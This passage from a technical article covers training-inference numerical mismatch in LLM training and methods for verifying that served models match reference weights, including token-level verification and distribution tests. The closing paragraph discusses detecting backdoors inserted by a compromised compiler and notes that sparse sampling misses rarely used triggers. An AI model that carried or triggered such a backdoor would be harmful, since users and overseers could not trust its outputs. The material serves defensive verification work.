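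The differences compound over a long answer. If the training library gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the serving software does, its probability for a 1,000-token answer is 2.7 times as high. The basic learning method assumes that the answers came from exactly the model it is updating, and these differences make that assumption false.

Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this purpose is an average over the generated tokens:

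mismatch = average of log(probability in serving software / probability in training library)

The mismatch is zero when the two programs agree. In one experiment without correction, the mismatch eventually jumped and the model's scores collapsed. When the researchers weighted the updates by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, the mismatch stayed around 0.001 and training remained stable. Training was also stable when they made both programs produce identical bits, which reduced the mismatch to zero.

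The number format matters too. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing bfloat16 with float16, another 16-bit format, and reports that this makes training more stable. Float16 covers a smaller range of values but has three more binary digits of precision, so its rounding errors are eight times smaller.

The mismatch is also a useful warning sign. A team doing reinforcement learning already has two programs that calculate the same probabilities for every generated token, so comparing their outputs as a differential test takes almost no extra work. A sudden rise in the mismatch after a software update suggests a fault in one of the programs. Teams should record the mismatch before applying any correction, because the correction can keep training stable while the fault remains.

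### Testing what users receive

A team can test a model in four stages on its way to users:

1. Run the compiled and uncompiled versions on the same fixed inputs, including unusual lengths and batch sizes, and repeat the runs to find caching bugs.
2. Give the served text to a reference program and compare the token probabilities.
3. If the probabilities or the random seed are unavailable, test whether the served answers and the reference answers have the same distribution.
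4. Repeat the second or third test in production, by sending requests through the same route as users do and by checking a sample of real answers.

Simply comparing the output texts doesn't work well. Horace He and colleagues asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, with a setting that always selects the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then a tiny numerical difference changed one word and everything after it. The answers differed because the kernels added numbers in an order that depended on how many requests the server was processing at once. With kernels that always use the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these kernels increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

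Comparing one token at a time avoids the problem, because the reference receives the served text up to that point and only has to judge the next token. If the server normally chooses tokens at random, the reference also needs the server's random seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe such a method in *DiFR*. One common way to choose a token is to add a seeded random number to each token's score and take the highest total. For example:

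| Token | Score in the reference | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| France | 1.90 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| Europe | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

The reference chooses "France" by a lead of 0.20. If rounding changes each score by at most 0.01, it can't overturn that lead, so a correct server will also choose "France". If the server returned "Paris", something other than rounding must have changed the scores. If the lead had been only 0.005, rounding alone could explain a different choice. The verifier therefore measures how far each served token scores below the reference's choice and averages this over many tokens.

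Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this method detects a server that secretly stores the weights with only 4 bits per number to save memory. Given about 300 tokens from a correct server and 300 from a 4-bit server, the method ranks the 4-bit server as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. This figure measures how well the method separates the two cases, but a team still has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm.

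Customers often have neither the weights nor the seed, so they have to compare distributions. Suppose a trusted copy of a model answers "yes" to a certain question in 600 of 1,000 attempts, and the service does so in 540. The standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The difference of 0.06 is 2.7 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about seven times in 1,000. With 100 attempts each, the same difference would be less than one standard error. If the customer tried 20 questions and only this one stood out, the evidence would be weaker, because at least one of 20 tests is much more likely to look unusual by chance than a single test is. The customer should then repeat that question with new samples.

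For longer answers, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) propose a more general test in *Model Equality Testing*. It measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets:

difference = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

If the average similarities are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.25, the difference is 0.12. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester repeatedly mixes the answers, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates the difference. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give 0.12 or more, the original sets probably come from different distributions.

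With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those produced by Meta's published weights. The test doesn't show why the answers differed. A provider may have used smaller number formats to save money, changed a setting or made a mistake.

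The distribution test also needs a trusted set of answers. If a model's weights are secret, customers can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a new fault, but not one that was there from the beginning.

None of these tests finds a backdoor unless the inputs contain the trigger. Checking real requests helps, because the attacker eventually has to use the trigger. A team can run the recorded answers through a clean, uncompiled reference model, which will probably assign an extremely low probability to a response that a compromised compiler inserted. This takes much less time than generating the answers again, because the reference model can process a finished answer in a single forward pass. But a team that checks only a random 1% of answers will probably miss a trigger that an attacker uses once or twice.
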